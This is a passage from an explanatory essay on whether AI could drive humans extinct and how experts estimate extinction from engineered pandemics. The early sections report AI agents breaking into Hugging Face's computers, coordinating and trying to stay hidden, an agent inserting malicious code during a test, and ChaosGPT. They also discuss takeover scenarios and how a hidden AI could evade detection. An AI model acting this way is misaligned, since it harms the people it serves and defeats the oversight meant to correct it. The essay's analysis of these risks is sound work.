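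**An aim of extinction.** METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which is an unintended but very narrow goal. No AI is publicly known to have begun a biological weapons project, let alone one aimed at extinction. A person could also give an AI this aim. In 2023, an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted on social media, but achieved nothing.

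Researchers disagree about whether an AI would have to intend human extinction to cause it. RAND concluded that extinction by the three methods it studied would have to be intentional. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die because an AI uses the planet for something else, as animals die when people clear a forest. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which robots replace farmland with solar panels, also requires no intention to kill. An AI that already controlled the economy might cause extinction through indifference alone.

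**Control of physical systems.** The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can break into a real company's computers. Software can also damage physical equipment. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. But an AI that wanted to replace people would have to run power stations, which is harder than switching them off. Binder notes that language models now operate robot arms and fly drones, while other AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These abilities fall far short of running a factory or a laboratory unaided.

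**Help and concealment.** AI can persuade people, but nobody has shown that it can persuade them to help with mass murder. The agents at Hugging Face helped one another, which gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would coordinate. But those agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, whereas his scenario needs AIs with different owners and instructions to unite against all their owners. The agents also failed to stay hidden for long.

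**Survival without people.** AI is furthest from meeting this requirement. Denain and Rivière report that most buyers want humanoid robots for research or marketing, because few can yet do much useful work. Nobody has demonstrated a power station, a chip factory and a repair service that can keep one another running without human labour.

An AI of 2026 would therefore fail RAND's test. But a later AI may meet more than one of the requirements at once. Robots that could do most human work would give an AI that controlled them both physical power and a way to survive without people. Safeguards that rely on the AI lacking one of these could then fail at about the same time.

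### Whether an AI could maintain itself

Binder argues that even if robots could not do one task in 20, production could still grow about twentyfold, because people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. This is a good argument about economic growth, but it depends on people being alive to do that work. If everyone were dead, a single essential task that no machine could do might stop the whole system, so an AI that meant to kill everyone would need much more complete automation than rapid growth requires.

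Advanced chips are the most obvious difficulty. They depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, and the machines that print the finest patterns come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that such a complex industry, with its long lead times, could easily be the bottleneck for a robot economy. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, so producers could make up for the delays by expanding the industry.

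An AI that wanted only to survive would need less. It could keep some of its data centres running, store spare chips and use older designs that are easier to make. It might also pay or force people to do what robots could not. These options would give it more time, but as long as it needed people for any job, it would have to keep some of them alive.

### Whether people would notice in time

So far, AI systems that have behaved badly have usually left evidence. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, and a careful volunteer stopped the agent that tried to insert malicious code during AISI's test. People might use such warnings to prevent something worse. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

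Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have long been quiet may suddenly start fighting when they think they can win. An AI that waited for a good opportunity would give fewer warnings than one that attacked whenever it could. Known incidents are also mostly evidence about the systems that people caught, so they don't prove that others would fail to hide, though this limitation is not evidence that a hidden plot exists.

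Early detection would work best if an AI had to build everything in secret. Large factories, power lines and shipments of parts are hard to hide, and one suspicious official might expose them. In *AI 2027*, though, governments order the factories and celebrate their output. Inspectors would see nothing unusual in the buildings and would have to find out whose instructions the machines would ultimately obey. This is a case of the hidden loyalties problem in which the machines are secretly loyal to the AI itself.

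Detection might also come too late. If robots already ran hospitals, farms and power stations, switching them off could kill many people, and a government might hesitate even with good evidence. Keeping some human workers and manual controls would make it easier to act on a warning.

### Whether killing people would serve its goals

Some people think AI will have no reason to attack. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records three speakers who argued that a future shared with machines is not inherently threatening. They thought people and AI could develop together and would need each other. An AI that shared human values would not want to kill people, and an AI without those values might still find cooperation safer than a war it could lose.

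People and an AI are well protected from each other while each needs the other, but a robot workforce would end the AI's need for people. The AI might then see people as a danger, because they could try to shut it down or build a rival with different goals. It might also want their land and energy.

However, people might be no threat to an AI strong enough to kill them all. It could disarm them and prevent them from building rival AIs, and sparing them might take few of its resources. Only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI that could collect energy elsewhere in the solar system would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth's share. A slight concern for people, or a slight chance that they would be useful later, might be enough reason to leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can reliably give an AI even that much concern. An AI that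 had not yet reached space would also have more use for the Earth.

The AI would therefore have stronger reasons to take control than to kill people afterwards, which would require a further motive or complete indifference. If it had neither, people might survive under its control.

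## How likely experts think this is

Published estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic will destroy humanity or its future within about a century range from 1 in 30 to less than 1 in 500,000. There are no past cases to count, so every estimate depends at least partly on judgement. Several of the most quoted figures are for outcomes other than extinction.

In the best-known estimate, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 30. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could mean extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* puts the chance that such a pandemic will cause extinction over the same period at 1 in 500,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give three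 more estimates in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

Other figures come from groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and it published the results in 2023. The participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Williams sets out their answers on disease in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) covers much smaller epidemics. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

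| Source | Outcome | Period | Method and date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | Personal judgement, 2020 | 3.3 per cent |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | To 2100 | Median of a conference survey, 2008 | 2 per cent |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction or permanent collapse after a pandemic caused by risky research | A century | Calculation from laboratory risks, 2017 | 0.00016 to 0.008 per cent |
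| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from biological terrorism or war | A century | Extrapolation from past attacks and wars, 2017 | 0.014 per cent (terrorism), 0.005 per cent (war) |
| Fodor | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | A century | Multiplication of five probabilities, 2020 | 0.0002 per cent |
| Williams | Extinction from an engineered pathogen (fewer than 5,000 people left) | To 2100 | Tournament medians, 2022 | 1 per cent (biorisk experts), 0.01 per cent (superforecasters) |
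| Williams | At least 10 per cent of humanity killed by an engineered pathogen | To 2100 | Tournament medians, 2022 | 3 per cent (biorisk experts), 0.8 per cent (superforecasters) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | Median of 46 experts, 2025 | 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI reaches certain abilities |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Five years, to September 2030 | Average of experts' estimates, late 2025 | 21 per cent, or 12 per cent with practical countermeasures |
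| Turchin | Extinction caused by drones alone | Not stated | Personal judgement, about 2018 | About 1 per cent |

### Where experts and superforecasters part

The tournament asked about engineered pathogens at three levels of severity, and the two groups moved further apart as the outcome became worse.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
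|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 per cent of humanity dies | 4 per cent | 10.25 per cent | 2.6 |
| At least 10 per cent dies | 0.8 per cent | 3 per cent | 3.8 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 100 |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance that at least 10 per cent of people die shows roughly how often each group expected such a catastrophe to end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply about one in 80, and the experts' imply one in three. The groups disagreed fairly little about whether an engineered disease would kill hundreds of millions of people, but far more about whether anyone would survive it. These ratios are approximate because the median person on one question may not have been the median person on the other.

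The experts' estimate of 1 per cent also comes from very few people. The tournament began with 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the estimate is one person's answer. The organisers had recruited partly from people who study existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

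Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median prediction for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other attackers. The superforecasters, who thought extinction far less likely, expected about 0.19 such attacks in total. The experts may have been thinking of accidents, or of the years between 2050 and 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their general estimates with their specific ones, or may have had in mind routes that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

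Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters did better at predicting the Active Site laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the superforecasters' median forecast of the success rate for novices with AI was 16 per cent, while virologists expected 40 per cent and the actual rate was 5.2 per cent. But skill at predicting a trial a few months away may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100.

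### Estimates of smaller disasters

The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* gave a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, or about one person in 82,000. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team in April 2025. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 75 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 20 per cent at the lower estimate and 68 per cent at the higher one.

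After the Active Site trial found little benefit from AI, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to reconsider their estimates. The question was slightly broader because it also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Before the trial, the middle half of the answers had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently thought laboratory skill was important but not the only obstacle.

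Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The often-quoted figure of 12 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks assumes that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks of AI. If they do no more than they do now, the figure is 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5). That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

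The figures are high partly because the outcome is defined broadly. The category covers malicious software as well as autonomous, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, as would global democratic collapse. Even a million deaths would be about one in 8,200 people worldwide.

The method may also have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people may be reluctant to give any level almost no points. The experts gave all 24 risks, including much more familiar ones, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with countermeasures. The panel's figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while the tournament used medians. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and many had volunteered.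 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually concerned and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

### Robot forces alone

No survey or tournament described here asked about robot forces separately. The Delphi panel grouped them with cyberattacks and every other weapon, so its answers provide no separate figure for them. Turchin's estimate of 1 per cent for drones is one person's judgement.

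Estimates for AI as a whole cover much more than robot forces. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither figure shows how much of the danger would come from armed machines. Adding these numbers to the estimates for disease would also be a mistake, because a takeover in which an AI released a pathogen could count in both.

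There is no separate estimate of the extinction risk from robot forces, mainly because people began to study them only recently, and perhaps also because they are hard to separate from the AI or the government that would control them. The lack of an estimate does not mean they are safe. There is also no separate estimate for permanent subjugation by a robot force.

### Three methods, three answers

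Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing extinction by disease was worth the money, and needed only a rough estimate of the risk. They used three methods because they had little confidence in any one of them.

The paper's highest figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent from a natural one. The survey asked directly about extinction, but the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and nobody had tested how accurate their judgements were.

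For their lowest figure, they began with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. An earlier risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research took place in the United States. That gave a yearly chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse:

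0.016 per cent ÷ 10,000 = 1.6 in 100 million a year

0.8 per cent ÷ 10,000 = 8 in 10 million a year

They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very cautious. If the true share were 1 in 100, the result would be 100 times higher.

Their remaining method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Small attacks are common and large ones rare, and researchers have found that the numbers roughly follow a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times less likely. An attack that killed more than 5 billion would then be about 1 in 70,000 of all attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten of those enormous attacks would lead to extinction:

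(5 billion)^−0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = about 1.4 in a million a year

For war they used a slightly different exponent, 0.41. They assumed one new war every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for one in ten of the wars that killed over 5 billion, and that one in ten of those would end in extinction:

(5 billion)^−0.41 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = about 0.5 in a million a year

Over a century, the highest of these results is more than 10,000 times the lowest. This is partly because the survey covers every way an engineered pandemic might start, while each calculation covers only research, terrorism or war. But even added together, the calculations come to less than 0.03 per cent, far below the survey's 2 per cent.

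Most of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about the future. People at the conference could allow for biotechnology not yet developed, but the calculations assume that laboratories, attackers and wars continue much as before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say this leaves out the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people make advanced biological weapons. They warn that all their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

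### Extrapolating from past epidemics

A Pareto distribution is the standard mathematical form of a power law. If X is the share of humanity that epidemics kill in a year, then above some minimum m:

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

The tail index, α, measures how quickly worse years become rarer. Grilo's *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* applies it to records of epidemics from 1500 to 2023. By his adjusted figures, epidemics killed more than 1 per cent of people alive in 14 of those 524 years (2.7 per cent). A year in which everyone died would be 100 times as severe as one in which 1 per cent did. If α were 1, it would be 100 times rarer, with a yearly chance of 0.027 per cent. If α were 2, it would be 10,000 times rarer, with a yearly chance of 0.00027 per cent.

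The answer therefore depends heavily on α, and α depends on which years the analyst includes. Grilo fitted the distribution repeatedly, each time to a smaller group of the deadliest years. When he used years in which at least 1.31 per cent of humanity died, he estimated the yearly chance of extinction at about 1 in 1,200, which would be roughly 8 per cent over a century. With a cut-off of 7.3 per cent, the estimate was about 1 in a million. With only the two worst years, 1519 and 1520, it was about 1 in 7 × 10^33.

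That last number results from a small chance difference between the two years. By his figures, epidemics killed 10.1 per cent of humanity in one and 10.3 per cent in the other. The probability on the fitted curve halves between those two values, which makes a year ten times worse practically impossible. Grilo considers two years far too few to support such a result, and concludes only that past epidemics do not rule out extinction.

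The early figures are also doubtful. Grilo assumed that records from around 1520 captured only about 6 per cent of the true deaths, so he multiplied the recorded deaths by about 16, an adjustment he borrowed from his work on wars. In most of the worst years, diseases from Europe were also reaching the Americas, and no comparably large population today is isolated from the rest of humanity's diseases. One reader of the analysis found that a power law that falls faster at the extreme fits the same data well and gives much lower probabilities. Grilo guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion, far less than most of his fitted curves imply.

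Extrapolation assumes that the process behind past events will also produce the worst future one, but the limits that evolution sets on natural diseases might not bind a designer. The true risk from an engineered pandemic could therefore be much higher than the curve suggests. It could also be lower, because an engineered pandemic needs someone able and willing to cause it. Five centuries of data on plague and influenza contain almost no information about either factor.

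### Whether the high estimates have enough support

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord has not justified his estimate of 1 in 30. He finds that the evidence in *The Precipice* consists mostly of facts that sceptics also accept: laboratories have leaked pathogens, the Soviet Union had a huge weapons programme, and biotechnology is becoming cheaper. None of this shows that anyone could make a disease capable of ending humanity, which is the claim Ord needs to support.

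He thinks Ord also leaves out facts that point the other way. Ord gives the number of Soviet scientists and the size of their stockpiles but omits an expert's judgement that the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord describes Aum Shinrikyo as wanting to destroy humanity, although its leader expected his followers to survive. A thousand-page report on risky virus research, commissioned by the US government, included no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths. Others have suggested that an escaped modified virus could kill up to a billion people, which would still leave more than seven billion alive.

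One reply is that Ord's estimate covers a whole century. A reader of Thorstad points out that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it is now, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it makes the estimate depend on a forecast of technology, including defences. Fodor notes that far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it, so progress may help defenders more.

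Another reply is that the people who know most cannot publish what they know. The tournament's organisers kept the extinction questions out of the main debate and did not ask participants for written reasons, because discussing these questions might have produced dangerous ideas. Ord says his estimates draw on more than he could fit into the book. Publishing a detailed account of how to kill everyone would be reckless, so the lack of one does not show that there is no danger.

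However, secrecy only explains why the evidence is missing, and outsiders cannot tell whether an alarmed expert has good undisclosed reasons for concern. Trusted reviewers with different starting views could examine the sensitive arguments in private and publish only their conclusions, which would tell the public more than another survey. Until someone does this, Thorstad is right that the 1 in 30 estimate lacks publicly available support. The estimate may not be too high, but readers have little reason to prefer it to a much lower one.

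Very low estimates need support as well. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that Fodor's 1 in 500,000 is right, but allows a 1 per cent chance that Ord's 1 in 30 is right instead, would get a combined risk of about 1 in 3,000, almost all of it from the small chance that Ord is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly say that greater uncertainty about a tiny risk usually makes it larger. Thorstad could answer that this lets any frightening number dominate, however poor the reasons for it. He thinks some risks are so improbable that it is sensible to start from a chance of 1 in 10 billion or less. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about this starting point.

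### Multiplying the links

Fodor at least shows how he reached his figure. He divides extinction by an engineered pandemic into five conditions. A pathogen capable of it must be biologically possible (1 per cent), it must become feasible to make within a century (10 per cent), and someone must produce and release it (20 per cent). Public health measures must then fail in every major country (10 per cent), and medicine must fail too (10 per cent):

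0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

He says that nobody should take the exact numbers very seriously, but that readers can see which number they dispute. They can also see how quickly modest doubts accumulate. The five-link chain from weapon to extinction has about a 3 per cent chance of holding if each link has an even chance, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance if each link has a 10 per cent chance. The table shows the results for other invented numbers.

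| Assumptions | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent links at 50 per cent | 0.5^5 | 3.1 per cent |
| Five independent links at 10 per cent | 0.1^5 | 0.001 per cent |
| Five links that average 10 per cent but share a cause | 0.1 × 0.7^5 + 0.9 × 0.033^5 | 1.7 per cent |
| Ten separate routes, each with five links at 10 per cent | 1 − (1 − 0.1^5)^10 | 0.01 per cent |
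| Seven independent links at 50 per cent | 0.5^7 | 0.8 per cent |

The five links may share a cause that makes them all more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that future technology strongly favours attackers. Each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding if it does, and about a 3.3 per cent chance if it does not. Each link's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the probability that all five hold is 1.7 per cent, about 1,700 times higher than if they were independent.

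This weakens Fodor's result. He means each probability to assume that the earlier conditions have been met, which is the correct way to multiply events that depend on one another. His 10 per cent chance that medicine also fails therefore applies when the world already faces a pathogen able to cause extinction and public health has failed everywhere. That figure seems low in those circumstances. If public health and medicine each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the total probability would rise 25-fold, to 1 in 20,000.

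Having several possible routes to extinction also raises the total risk. An engineered disease, for example, might come from a state, a cult, an accident or an AI. Ten independent routes with a 1 in 100,000 chance each would together give a chance of about 1 in 10,000. In practice, one route is likely to account for most of the danger, so adding many remote possibilities raises the total only slightly.

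Adding barriers that an estimate left out lowers the total. If the 50 per cent chain left out two obstacles, such as the difficulty of testing a pathogen and of reaching isolated communities, and each had an even chance of stopping the attack, the result would fall from 3.1 to 0.8 per cent. But an analyst can also make almost any risk look tiny by dividing it into many steps and giving each a modest probability. Splitting one obstacle into three does not make it harder to overcome, so the probabilities of the three new steps should multiply to the probability of the original step.
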